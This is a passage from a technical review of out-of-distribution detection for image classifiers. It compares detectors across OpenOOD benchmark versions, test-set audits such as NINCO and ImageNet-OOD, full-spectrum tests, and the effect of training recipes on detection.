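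RMDS is a variant of the Mahalanobis detector that corrects for how far an image lies from the training data as a whole. The leads in the table favor the newer detectors because the winner of each column was picked after the results were known. If a single detector had been used for all four near-OOD tests, the largest average gain over MSP would have been about half a point, again from temperature scaling. On the far-OOD tests, the best single detector was ViM, which averaged 3.8 points more than MSP.

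The original Mahalanobis detector, its multi-layer version, Gram and RankFeat scored lower than MSP in all eight columns, and OpenGAN scored lower in all six of its columns. ODIN scored lower in five, including both CIFAR-10 columns, the dataset used for its headline result in 2017.

These results conflict with both the original papers and the smaller re-tests. ODIN was the best method for large photographs in Shafaei and colleagues' experiments, and both ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector beat MSP on 14 of Tajwar and colleagues' 16 pairs. The three groups used different networks, test images and ways of choosing settings, and nobody has changed these one at a time to find out which matter. Protocols that each compare the methods fairly can still rank them differently.

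### The gains that held up

Several methods still beat MSP in the shared tests, some by a wide margin. On far-OOD images for ImageNet-1K, ASH reached an AUROC of 95.74%, against 85.23% for MSP. This means ASH puts a familiar and an unfamiliar image in the wrong order in 4.3% of pairs instead of 14.8%, a reduction of more than two thirds. ReAct scored nearly as high as ASH.

On CIFAR-10, however, ASH trailed MSP by about 12 points on both near-OOD and far-OOD images. ReAct is safer, because it never trailed MSP by more than 1.5 points in any column. An engineer with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has good reason to use either method instead of MSP if they expect far-OOD images, which are easier to detect.

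Outlier exposure raised near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 88.03% to 94.82%, while classification accuracy fell by less than half a point. The gain cut the number of wrongly ordered pairs of in-distribution and OOD images by more than half, on a test where results had been hard to improve with post-hoc detectors. On CIFAR-100, near-OOD AUROC rose from 80.27% to 88.30%. Zhang and colleagues caution that the CIFAR-100 result owes much to the training outliers resembling Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. The same caution applies to the CIFAR-10 result, because that test uses the same outliers and also includes Tiny ImageNet.

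OpenOOD also states that outlier exposure doesn't seem to help with far-OOD images, but in its table, outlier exposure beat MSP on those images by 5.3 points for CIFAR-10 and 3.7 points for CIFAR-100. Several methods that use no outliers did better still. On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure beat MSP by 1.5 points on near-OOD images but trailed it by 1.1 points on far-OOD ones.

Two methods that change the training without using outliers also did well on CIFAR-10. RotPred, which also trains the model to predict how far an image has been rotated, reached 92.68% on near-OOD images and 96.62% on far-OOD ones. LogitNorm, which trains with logits scaled to a fixed length, reached 92.33% and 96.74%. Both beat MSP by between four and six points, several times the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, RotPred beat MSP by 10.6 points on far-OOD images but trailed it by 3.8 on near-OOD ones, and none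 of the 14 methods that change the training beat MSP in every column where the method has a result.

Zhang and colleagues' main conclusion is that there is "no single winner", with rankings that change a good deal from one dataset to another. They suggest that inconsistent evaluation in earlier papers is partly responsible, presumably because different methods were designed for different tests. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' claim of progress. The best detector for a given benchmark has improved, at least for far-OOD images, but nobody has found one that is best on most benchmarks.

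In a small trial outside classification, the ranking of the scores depended on the test images. Zhang and colleagues took a network that estimates a person's age from a photograph of their face and tested whether three simple scores could flag pictures that aren't faces. All three scores apply because the network computes a softmax over the ages 0 to 100. On pictures of textures, MSP had an AUROC of 58% and the energy score had 45%. On pictures of scenes, the energy score had 64% and MSP had 40%, which is worse than guessing, so testing on either set alone would have given a misleading ranking.

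### How the benchmark itself changed the verdict

For some methods, results differ as much between OpenOOD's two versions as they do between the original papers. On ImageNet near-OOD images, KNN scored 80.8% to MSP's 69.3% in version 1, but 71.10% to MSP's 76.02% in version 1.5, even though both versions used a ResNet-50 as the base classifier.

The documented change is in the test images. Yang and colleagues used four near-OOD sets for ImageNet: Species and iNaturalist (plants and animals), OpenImage-O, and ImageNet-O, whose makers selected images that fool MSP on a ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues replaced all four with SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories, and NINCO, a smaller set checked by hand. They moved iNaturalist and OpenImage-O to the far-OOD group, where KNN still beats MSP by five points. Much of KNN's advantage therefore remains on images formerly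 labeled near-OOD.

Like KNN, other post-hoc detectors did worse relative to MSP in OpenOOD version 1.5 than in version 1. Of the 12 others with ImageNet results in both versions, nine beat MSP on near-OOD images in version 1 and three did in version 1.5. ViM went from ten points ahead of MSP to four points behind.

The CIFAR-10 results also suggest that the change of test images affected the ImageNet results. Both versions used CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10, apart from some removed images, and KNN led MSP by 3.6 points in the first version and 2.6 in the second. However, the method of choosing settings also changed, and Zhang and colleagues mention fixing bugs in the code. Neither paper separates the effects of these changes on ImageNet.

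By contrast, outlier exposure's AUROC on CIFAR-10 near-OOD images rose from 76.4% in version 1, ten points below MSP, to 94.82% in version 1.5, seven points above MSP. The finding that extra unfamiliar images seemed unnecessary did not hold in version 1.5, where outlier exposure has the best near-OOD score in the main results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200.

Several causes of this rise are documented. In version 1, the training outliers were all of Tiny ImageNet, which Yang and colleagues acknowledged was "not purely OOD". Some of its images show things that are also in CIFAR-10, so the method trained the classifier to be unsure about familiar objects. They also wrote that they hadn't tuned the method for this kind of data. Outlier exposure in version 1 also lowered classification accuracy on CIFAR-100, to 51.4% from the standard classifier's 77.1%. In version 1.5, accuracy with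 outlier exposure was 76.84%.

The other methods that train on outliers provide a rough check. MCD, which trains two classifier heads to disagree about the outliers, had an AUROC of 25.7% on CIFAR-10 near-OOD images in version 1. It ranked about three quarters of the pairs the wrong way round, which suggests that something went wrong in the training or the scoring. In version 1.5 it scored 91.03%. UDG, which is designed to filter familiar images out of its outliers before using them, barely changed, from 91.9% to 89.91%. This is what one would expect if contaminated outliers were the main problem. The training settings and code may also have changed, so the comparison doesn't prove that they were.

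In version 1, the training outliers overlapped with the test categories, which should have helped outlier exposure. But the method's score rose by 18 points after Zhang and colleagues removed the overlap, so something else in version 1 must have hurt the method more than the overlap helped it.

One discrepancy between versions 1 and 1.5 has no documented cause. On CIFAR-100 near-OOD images, the energy score gets 71.3% in version 1 and the maximum logit gets 81.0%. The two detectors should do almost equally well, and in version 1.5 they do, at 80.91% and 81.05%. The test images can't explain the gap, because MSP scored nearly the same in both versions (80.1% and 80.27%). A badly chosen temperature in version 1 or one of the bugs could explain it. Someone who read only version 1 would conclude that the energy score is about nine points worse than MSP on this benchmark, but in version 1.5 it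 is slightly better.

A neutral re-test can also be unfair to a new method. A method's designers know how to train it and have a strong incentive to get it working, while a benchmark team that implements dozens of methods can't give each one the same attention. When a re-implementation scores far below the original paper, the original result may have been too optimistic or the re-implementation may be faulty, and the score alone doesn't show which. The low results for OpenGAN and RankFeat in OpenOOD version 1.5 need the same caution. RankFeat's AUROC on ImageNet-200's far-OOD images was 38%, below the 50% expected from chance, which is hard to explain by a weak idea alone.

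MSP is less exposed to this risk because it takes one line of code and has no settings, so there are few ways to implement it incorrectly. Its scores on the CIFAR benchmarks changed by little more than a point between versions.

### The cost of running a detector

Most papers on detection ignore the time and memory a detector needs. Zhang and colleagues timed the methods on batches of 200 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 on a single graphics card, and averaged five runs. MSP, the maximum logit and ReAct added little to the classifier's own running time. Others, including KNN, ASH, RotPred and CIDER, could take orders of magnitude longer.

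KNN searches through the features of the training images, of which ImageNet has 1.2 million. On CIFAR-100, which has 50,000, Yang and colleagues recorded total times of 85 seconds for KNN and 77 for MSP. These timings are rough, since the maximum logit took 57 seconds for nearly the same calculation as MSP. ODIN, which needs a second run and a gradient step, took 267 seconds.

ASH's slowness matters more, because ASH has the largest gain over MSP of any post-hoc detector in the benchmark. It is also a little surprising, since ASH only edits the activations of one layer, and a better implementation might be faster. In the current timings, ReAct is almost as fast as MSP, and its AUROC on ImageNet's far-OOD images is about two points lower than ASH's.

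Memory use divides the methods in a similar way. MSP and the maximum logit store nothing extra. KNN, CIDER and the Mahalanobis detector all need feature vectors from the training images, and their memory use grows with the number of vectors stored. That may be too much for a camera or a car, even if a server has room.

### The leaderboard

With version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues opened a public leaderboard and released an evaluator that scores a trained classifier in a few lines of code. They wanted other research groups to submit results so that a new detector would no longer need its own private comparison. When they published, the highest near-OOD score on ImageNet-1K was 82.16%, about six points above plain MSP. ASH achieved it on a classifier trained with augmented images.

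The protocol is still in use. In 2026, FOLD outperformed MSP under this protocol by an average of 2.9 points. This lead is much smaller than those in the 2017 and 2018 papers, but it is easier to interpret because the test images are fixed and separate from the tuning images.

A public leaderboard can't prevent every kind of overfitting. The test images are available to everyone, so a group can try many variants of a detector and submit the one that happens to score best, without formally tuning on the test data. The rules on validation images remove the most direct leak, but this kind of selection can still produce gains of a few tenths of a point.

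## Audits of the test images

A shared protocol tests every detector on the same images, but some images in the "unfamiliar" sets show classes that the classifier was trained on. Others differ from the training images in sharpness or source as well as in subject, so a detector can flag them based on those differences alone. Either flaw can make a detector look better than MSP when it isn't, or hide a real improvement.

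### How mislabelled images limit AUROC

Suppose that 20 of the 100 images in an unfamiliar test set show known classes. A correct detector scores these 20 like any other familiar image, so each has an even chance of scoring above or below a random familiar one. Even if the detector ranks the other 80 perfectly, its expected AUROC is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%. If c is the share of mislabelled images, the highest AUROC it can expect is 100% − 50% × c.

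highest AUROC for a correct detector = 1 − c/2

A detector can exceed this ceiling only by wrongly scoring the mislabelled images lower than ordinary familiar ones, which the test counts as correct.

The same flaw can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose 40% of the unfamiliar set is mislabelled because known objects are visible in the background. Detector A recognises those objects, so it separates the mislabelled images from familiar ones only at chance level. It scores every truly unfamiliar image below every familiar one, and its AUROC is 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80%. Detector B ranks the truly unfamiliar images correctly in only 90% of pairs, but it misses the background objects and scores every mislabelled image below every familiar one. Its AUROC is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 100% = 94%. Without the mislabelled images, A would score 100% and B 90%.

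### Known objects in ImageNet's test sets

In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the main sets of unfamiliar images used with ImageNet, looking for objects from ImageNet's thousand classes. They ignored unclear cases, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample. The table gives some of their results, with the ceiling that each share implies.

| Test set | Images showing a known class | Highest AUROC for a correct detector |
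|---|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5% | 70.3% |
| Species (animals, plants and fungi) | 57.0% | 71.5% |
| SSB-hard (other ImageNet categories) | 41.6% | 79.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 87.2% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 89.9% |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 4.9% | 97.6% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 98.8% |

Some of these errors affect whole categories. The Places set has a hayfield category, but "hay" is an ImageNet class. The fungi, the largest group in Species, mostly coincide with the ImageNet class "mushroom". Other errors affect single images, such as a photograph of the sky that includes a plane or a "striped" texture that is the side of a zebra.

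Bitterwolf and colleagues show how better classifiers can score worse on such images. In a photograph of an empty desert road, a strong vision transformer recognised a pole, an ImageNet class, and its high confidence counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 missed the pole, had low confidence, and got credit for detecting an unfamiliar image.

SSB-hard is one of the two near-OOD sets for ImageNet in OpenOOD 1.5. If the benchmark's copy has the same proportion of known objects as the sample, a correct detector can't average more than about 90% on the two sets, even if the other set is clean. The best near-OOD score when the benchmark came out was 82.16%, so a correct detector would have had room to improve on it by at most about 8 points, rather than 18.

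On the far-OOD sets (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O), ASH scored 95.74%, above the average ceiling of 94.5%. The difference is small enough to be sampling error, and the ceiling rises to 95.4% with a version of Textures that omits "honeycombed" and three other categories that match ImageNet classes. Still, a detector that beat ASH on these images might do so partly by rejecting known objects.

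Mislabelled images can also make a newer detector's improvement over MSP look smaller than it is. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested a vision transformer on their samples before and after removing the images with known objects. With familiar images as the positive class, FPR95 fell more for the newer Mahalanobis detector than for MSP. It fell by 33.2 points for Mahalanobis and 25.6 for MSP on Species, and by 26.3 and 19.6 points on Places.

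### NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement test set, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), with 5,879 images in 64 categories. They chose varied categories that were hard to distinguish from ImageNet's classes, then inspected every image themselves instead of hiring labellers. To help them remember the thousand ImageNet classes, they displayed a vision transformer's top five predictions beside each image. They removed any image in which an object from one of those classes was at least partly visible, along with doubtful cases and pictures that showed only an animal's tracks or remains.

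They interpreted the class names broadly. ImageNet's orangutan class lists the scientific name of the Bornean species but also the plain word "orangutan", so they didn't count a Sumatran orangutan as unfamiliar. They did count a northern elephant seal as unfamiliar, because it isn't a sea lion.

They then tested MSP and ten other detectors on 26 ImageNet classifiers, averaging the results over NINCO's categories. The table shows how many classifiers each of eight detectors beat MSP on in their full results, not counting ties. "Relative Mahalanobis" is the detector called RMDS in OpenOOD. "Cosine similarity" measures the angle between an image's features and the mean features of the closest class.

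| Detector | Lower FPR than MSP, out of 26 | Higher AUROC than MSP, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 11 | 5 |
| Maximum logit | 16 | 6 |
| ReAct | 14 | 6 |
| KNN | 10 | 13 |
| Mahalanobis | 15 | 22 |
| ViM | 17 | 22 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 22 | 26 |
| Cosine similarity | 23 | 25 |

Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that many detectors do not consistently improve on MSP, and the first four rows support this. They also write that only the relative Mahalanobis and cosine-based detectors improve on it "fairly consistently" in FPR. Relative Mahalanobis was more consistent by AUROC, beating MSP on all 26 classifiers by 1.9 to 9.7 points.

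The two measures can rank detection scores differently even on the same classifier. With the transformer DeiT3, the energy score accepted fewer unfamiliar images than MSP at the usual threshold (56.3% against 61.8%), but its AUROC was six points lower.

Some of the largest gains came from using feature-based detectors on classifiers pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger dataset with about 21,000 categories. The table gives FPR for five classifiers, including the most favourable and some of the least favourable.

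| Classifier | Extra training data | MSP | Mahalanobis | ViM | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (transformer) | ImageNet-21K | 51.9% | 27.5% | 32.6% | 31.2% |
| BiT (convolutional) | ImageNet-21K | 67.8% | 50.0% | 40.7% | 45.1% |
| Swin v2 (transformer) | ImageNet-21K | 51.1% | 62.8% | 54.8% | 53.8% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | None | 72.4% | 85.9% | 78.6% | 69.5% |
| EfficientNet-B7 (convolutional) | JFT, 300 million images | 63.2% | 87.4% | 89.2% | 68.7% |

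On clean images, the Mahalanobis detector with the ViT nearly halved the number of unfamiliar images accepted and raised AUROC from 87.2% to 95.0%. With a ResNet-50, however, the same detector did much worse than MSP.

The best combination, the ViT with the Mahalanobis detector, still failed on some categories. It accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often took for sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which it took for bagels. A ViT trained to recognise ImageNet-21K's categories identified 92% of the seals as fur seals, so the photographs contain enough information to tell the two animals apart.

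### Black frames and other unit tests

Bitterwolf and colleagues also made 17 sets of synthetic images, which they call unit tests after the small checks that programmers run on software. Some are plain black, white or grey, like the output of a broken or covered camera, and others contain noise or simple patterns. The researchers suggest counting a test as failed if the detector accepts more than 10% of the images.

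ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed several of these tests on at least 21 of the 26 classifiers, while cosine similarity did so on only seven. On a ConvNeXt convolutional network trained only on ImageNet, ViM and Mahalanobis accepted every black, white and grey image, and MSP accepted none. But MSP accepted 60.5% of the images in another test on the same network.

These failures show that a detector with a good average on photographs can be completely wrong about a simple input. But they matter less than they may seem to, because a few lines of code can catch an entirely black frame before it reaches the classifier. Bitterwolf and colleagues also keep the unit tests out of their averages, since the images aren't typical photographs.

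### ImageNet-OOD and differences in appearance

Removing known objects doesn't remove the differences in appearance between images from different sources. A detector that relies on those differences can't use them to detect an unfamiliar object in an ordinary photograph.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to separate the two kinds of shift by building a test set with new classes but little change in appearance. They took all the images from ImageNet-21K, since its makers collected them in the same way as the thousand-class ImageNet. They then removed categories in several steps:

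- They removed the thousand known classes, along with any broader or narrower category, such as "frozen dessert", which includes the known class "ice cream".
- They removed all living things, because the category tree is unreliable there. For example, "herbivore" isn't listed above "cattle".
- They removed categories that a coarser reading of the known classes would include. A classifier trained on dogs and vehicles may in effect have learnt "animal" and "vehicle", and it's then unclear whether a cat is a new class or just an unusual animal.
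- They spent 20 hours choosing categories that people can tell from the known classes by eye, which excluded pairs such as viola and violin.

ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 images in 637 categories. A final review for mislabelled images took six hours, or about 0.7 seconds per image if one person looked at all of them. NINCO's checks were probably more thorough, and some known objects may remain in ImageNet-OOD. ImageNet-OOD also has no categories of living things, which make up more than half of NINCO's categories.

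Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives the average AUROC on OpenImage-O, whose images come from another collection, and on ImageNet-OOD.

| Detector | OpenImage-O | Lead over MSP | ImageNet-OOD | Lead over MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | | 79.8% | |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 3.3 | 80.5% | 0.7 |
| Energy score | 87.6% | 3.0 | 79.9% | 0.1 |
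| Maximum cosine | 85.8% | 1.2 | 80.7% | 0.9 |
| ViM | 88.9% | 4.3 | 79.8% | 0.0 |
| ASH | 90.1% | 5.5 | 79.5% | −0.3 |
| ReAct | 82.7% | −1.9 | 63.4% | −16.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | −8.6 | 64.8% | −15.0 |
| KNN | 76.0% | −8.6 | 59.3% | −20.5 |

ASH's 5.5-point lead and ViM's 4.3-point lead disappeared. Maximum cosine had the largest remaining lead, at 0.9 points, although the caption to the published results gives the best improvement as 0.7.

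The last three rows are weaker evidence, because those detectors did worse than MSP on both sets. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky used the settings each detector's inventors recommended for ImageNet, which may not suit all 13 networks. ReAct, for instance, did much better than MSP on OpenOOD's far-OOD images, which include OpenImage-O.

The results don't contradict the gains on NINCO either. The Mahalanobis detector did best on NINCO with a transformer trained on much more data, while all 13 networks that Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested are convolutional. They also didn't test relative Mahalanobis, the most consistent detector on NINCO by AUROC.

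### Is appearance the reason?

ImageNet-OOD has different categories from OpenImage-O and is also harder for MSP, so the newer detectors could have lost their lead over MSP for another reason. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky therefore compared ImageNet-OOD with ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in unusual styles. They divided each set into 100 groups and measured each group's distance from the nearest ImageNet images, using features from a separate network not trained on ImageNet. At similar distances, the energy score, ViM and ReAct were better at flagging known objects in unusual styles than new objects, and the difference was statistically significant.

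They also zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence, a higher MSP than for 95.3% of the images in ImageNet-OOD. ViM scored the original photograph above more than 99% of those images, but the zoomed version above only 61.6%. This is a single example, though it fits the comparison between groups.

A third check used five ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network hasn't learnt any classes, so a detector based on it should score about 50%, as these detectors did on ImageNet-OOD. However, they tended to flag heavily blurred photographs and to score noisy ones as more familiar than the originals. The detectors can therefore respond to blur and noise without any knowledge of the classes, though a trained network might learn to ignore such differences.

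### Resized scenes and ImageNet-O

Two well-known test sets have flaws that favour opposite sides. One is the set of shrunken LSUN and Tiny ImageNet photographs that Liang and colleagues released with ODIN. *CSI* (2020), which proposes its own detector, reports that an incorrect resizing procedure left artefacts in these images, and that simple pixel statistics are enough to detect them. For example, shrinking a photograph by dropping pixels instead of averaging them leaves jagged edges that the CIFAR training images don't have. The researchers made corrected versions of the LSUN and Tiny ImageNet images.

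These artefacts may favour newer detectors over MSP, but they can't explain all of ODIN's original gain. With the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN lowered FPR95 nearly as much on the cropped Tiny ImageNet patches, which were not shrunk, as on the shrunken images.

ImageNet-O has the opposite bias. To make it difficult, Hendrycks and other researchers searched ImageNet-21K for images from supposedly unfamiliar categories that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, and kept 2,000 of them. MSP fails when a network is highly confident about an unfamiliar image, so the set consists of MSP's mistakes on that ResNet-50.

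Suppose MSP and a rival detector each wrongly accept 100 out of 1,000 unfamiliar images, 50 of which are the same for both. The detectors are equally good. But if a researcher builds a test set from the 100 images MSP accepted, MSP gets all of them wrong and the rival only 50. Choosing the rival's 100 mistakes instead would reverse the result. The bias should be weaker if the test uses a different classifier, because its mistakes are partly different.

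Selecting images for high confidence also tends to collect ones that the network classifies correctly. If a photograph labelled "pickle" actually shows a cucumber, which is a known class, a good classifier will be confident about it. This may explain some of the known objects that Bitterwolf and colleagues found in a fifth of their ImageNet-O sample.

### Full-spectrum detection

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky kept changes in appearance small. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) instead proposed a test that deliberately includes such changes and requires the detector to treat known classes as familiar even when they look different from the training images.

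In the test on handwritten digits, the classifier trains on MNIST. Photographed house numbers from SVHN count as familiar because they show the same ten digits. Letters and clothing are near-OOD, and textures, objects and scenes are far-OOD. In the test on medical images, the classifier learns to identify COVID-19 from chest X-rays in one Spanish image bank. Chest X-rays from two other sources count as familiar, while bone X-rays and CT scans are near-OOD.

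Yang, Zhou and Liu report that the energy score completely failed to separate familiar from unfamiliar images on the digits. They propose a detector, SEM, designed to subtract the effect of style.

SEM = log p(x) − log p(x_n)

Here x is a list of features from the end of the network, which reflect both subject and style. The style features x_n are the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the first layer. SEM fits a density model to each list and subtracts the log density of x_n from that of x. Suppose an ordinary digit has log densities of −6 for x and −1 for x_n, so its score is −5. A digit in an unusual style might have −20 and −15, which also gives −5. An unfamiliar object in an ordinary style might have −20 and −1, which gives −19. The method assumes that subject and style are statistically independent, which is doubtful when, say, most pictures of ships have a blue background.

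Zhang and colleagues added full-spectrum tests to OpenOOD 1.5. For ImageNet, these tests add to the familiar images ImageNet-C, which has corruptions such as blur and noise; ImageNet-R, which has restyled pictures; and ImageNet-V2, a newly collected sample of the same classes. The unfamiliar images stay the same. The table gives the AUROC of MSP, GradNorm and SHE with a ResNet-50. SHE compares an image's features with stored features of training images.

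| Detector | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, standard | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02% | 60.79% | 85.23% | 72.32% |
| GradNorm | 72.96% | 62.70% | 90.25% | 83.49% |
| SHE | 73.78% | 61.21% | 90.92% | 83.04% |

MSP lost 15 points on near-OOD images and 13 on far-OOD images. GradNorm lost less, so it went from 3 points behind MSP to 2 ahead on near-OOD images, and its lead over MSP on far-OOD images grew from 5 points to 11. The claim that newer detectors are more sensitive to appearance than MSP therefore doesn't hold for all of them. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested neither GradNorm nor SHE.

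MOS, which first sorts the classes into broad groups, had the smallest drop in near-OOD score of any method, from 72.85% to 66.17%. Training on augmented images also helped. AugMix, which mixes several altered versions of each training image, raised SHE's near-OOD score from 61.21% to 69.66%, but raised MSP's only to 63.14%.

One objection to these tests is that they change only the familiar images. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) argues that they ignore differences in appearance between the familiar and unfamiliar sets, which makes it hard to measure the two kinds of shift separately. For example, if every sketch in a test shows a known class, a detector can score well by accepting all sketches. The paper's benchmark, ImageNet-FS-X, prevents this by matching the appearance of the unfamiliar images to that of the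 familiar ones.

### Whether a detector should flag a change in appearance

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why a detector shouldn't flag a known object that looks different. A person sorting pictures of dogs and cars wouldn't call a blurry dog something new. And if the system declines to answer whenever the detector flags an image, it throws away correct answers on the blurred and restyled images that researchers have worked hard to make classifiers handle. Yang, Zhou and Liu similarly argue that treating such images as OOD contradicts machine learning's main goal of generalising beyond the training data.

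Classifiers often get these images wrong, which is the argument for flagging them. In the full-spectrum ImageNet test, the ResNet-50 was 54.35% accurate on the images that the detector was supposed to accept, compared with 76.18% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. MSP tends to be low for wrong predictions, so part of its fall in AUROC probably comes from flagging images that the classifier mislabeled, which a safety engineer might want it to do.

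Other researchers try to detect changes in appearance, called covariate shift. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) defines this shift using an image's frequencies. A filter separates the low frequencies, which contain broad shapes, from the high frequencies, which contain fine detail. In covariate shift, the broad shapes keep the same distribution, but the detail that goes with them changes, as when a lens blurs. In semantic shift, the broad shapes change. This definition is precise and needs no labels, but it doesn't always match the usual one, which is based on classes. Two breeds of dog may differ mainly in fine detail, and a cartoon of a dog changes the broad shapes without changing the class.

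The disagreement is partly about what the system does after it flags an image. If it refuses to answer, flagging every X-ray from a second hospital would make the classifier useless there, even if most of its diagnoses were correct. If it only tells an engineer that the images have changed, flagging them all does little harm and could prompt a check of the classifier's accuracy at the new hospital. A single score can't tell an X-ray taken on a new machine from a picture of something other than a chest, so a hospital that wants to treat them differently needs two detectors.

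## Experiments that change the classifier

A post-hoc detector can use only the outputs and features of a trained network, so its advantage over MSP may depend on which network its designers chose. Most of the comparisons so far fixed the classifier and varied the score, but several groups have run the same scores on classifiers that differ in training, architecture or subject matter.

### Better training in open-set recognition

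Papers on open-set recognition usually report large gains over MSP. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) asked whether an ordinary classifier could match the specialised methods just by classifying more accurately.

They first trained a small convolutional network for the standard open-set tests, using ordinary training and two versions of ARPL. ARPL is a specialised method that learns, for each class, a point in feature space representing everything outside that class. Across datasets from MNIST to Tiny ImageNet, the correlation between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC was 0.95.

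That figure mixes easy datasets with hard ones. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and easy to tell from unseen digits, while Tiny ImageNet is hard in both respects, so some correlation would appear even if making a given classifier more accurate didn't improve detection. A second test avoids this by using ImageNet as the familiar dataset throughout. Vaze and colleagues tested published classifiers from several families on 1,000 unfamiliar categories similar to ImageNet's classes and 1,000 dissimilar ones. The correlation was 0.88 for the similar categories and 0.63 for the dissimilar ones. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 for both. A vision transformer didn't fit the trend, but its pre-training data included the "unfamiliar" categories, so its result is hard to interpret.

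They then improved the baseline by training it for 600 passes through the data, with stronger augmentation, better learning-rate schedules and label smoothing, and by scoring images with the maximum logit instead of MSP. This baseline set new records on four of the six standard benchmarks. The same training also improved the best version of ARPL, but its results were almost the same as the baseline's. Much of ARPL's published lead had therefore come from comparison with a poorly trained classifier. Because they changed the score as well as the training, the result doesn't show that MSP would have caught up through training alone.

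Vaze and colleagues explain the correlation through calibration. With unlimited data, the usual loss is lowest when the classifier's probabilities match how often it is right, so a more accurate classifier should be better calibrated and less confident when it is likely to be wrong. This is only a partial explanation, because calibration concerns images from the training distribution. A classifier could be perfectly calibrated on cats and dogs and still give a 99% probability that a teapot is a cat.

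### Fifty-six versions of one network

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) collected 56 ImageNet ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained, and ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each. They used eight sets of unfamiliar images, including OpenOOD's near-OOD and far-OOD sets, MNIST, FashionMNIST and the synthetic unit tests from NINCO. None of the training recipes was designed to help OOD detection.

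The table gives some results from the supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors*. AUROC is the average over all detectors and test sets.

| Training | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, strong | 54.55% | 70.62% |
| Adversarial, moderate | 70.50% | 85.99% |
| Original ResNet-50 recipe | 76.19% | 89.07% |
| AugMix | 77.63% | 89.72% |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 84.13% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 79.65% |
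| timm A2 (modern recipe) | 79.86% | 86.74% |
| TorchVision 2 (modern recipe) | 80.92% | 74.33% |

Adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network, lowered both accuracy and AUROC. The results therefore agree with Vaze and colleagues up to the accuracy of the original recipe, but not above it. Only two of the other 55 networks, trained with AugMix and AutoAugment, had a higher average AUROC than the original. All ten modern recipes were more accurate than the original but worse for detection. TorchVision 2 had the highest accuracy of all and the second-lowest AUROC.

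Krumpl and colleagues summarise this with Spearman's correlation, which compares rank orders. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 for classifiers up to the original recipe's accuracy, −0.08 for those above it, and 0.04 overall. The correlation between accuracy and FPR95 was −0.04 overall.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.88 and 0.63 that Vaze and colleagues found on ImageNet. Krumpl and colleagues report that their correlation of 0.04 is highly statistically significant, which it would not be with only 56 averages, so they must have pooled thousands of results from individual detectors and test sets. Differences between detectors and between test sets add scatter unrelated to accuracy, which pushes the correlation towards zero. The results for the modern recipes are better evidence against the idea that higher accuracy always improves detection.

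The studies also differ in why one classifier is more accurate than another. In the ImageNet test by Vaze and colleagues, the classifiers differed mainly in architecture. Krumpl and colleagues varied only the training recipe, and some recipes improve accuracy while making the network less confident. Two examples are MixUp, which trains on blends of two images with blended labels, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image onto another and mixes the labels to match.

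Label smoothing, which TorchVision 2 combines with MixUp and CutMix, shows how a training method can affect a detector. With 1,000 classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the target probability is 90.01% for the correct class and 0.01% for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds the others by 9.1. Widening the gap further raises the loss, whereas in ordinary training it always lowers the loss. Smoothing therefore discourages very high scores for clear familiar images. Krumpl and colleagues found that MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2 compressed the network's features and narrowed the range of the maximum logit, so familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped more.

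However, Vaze and colleagues also used label smoothing, and their results improved. They tested a few scores on smaller datasets, while Krumpl and colleagues averaged over 21 detectors, some of which got much worse than others. ReAct and SCALE, which both alter the activations, clearly got worse at high accuracy. GEN hardly got worse, and KL matching, which compares an image's class probabilities with the typical pattern for each class, didn't get worse at all.

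The supplement also divides the variation in AUROC among its sources. The type of unfamiliar image accounted for 34%, the detector alone for 7% and the classifier alone for 10%. The particular pairing of detector and classifier accounted for another 21%, so a detector that does well on one ResNet-50 may do badly on another. A benchmark with one classifier per dataset can't measure this effect. Without the near-OOD images, on which all the detectors had trouble, the pairing's share rose to about a third.

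### Wrong labels in the training data

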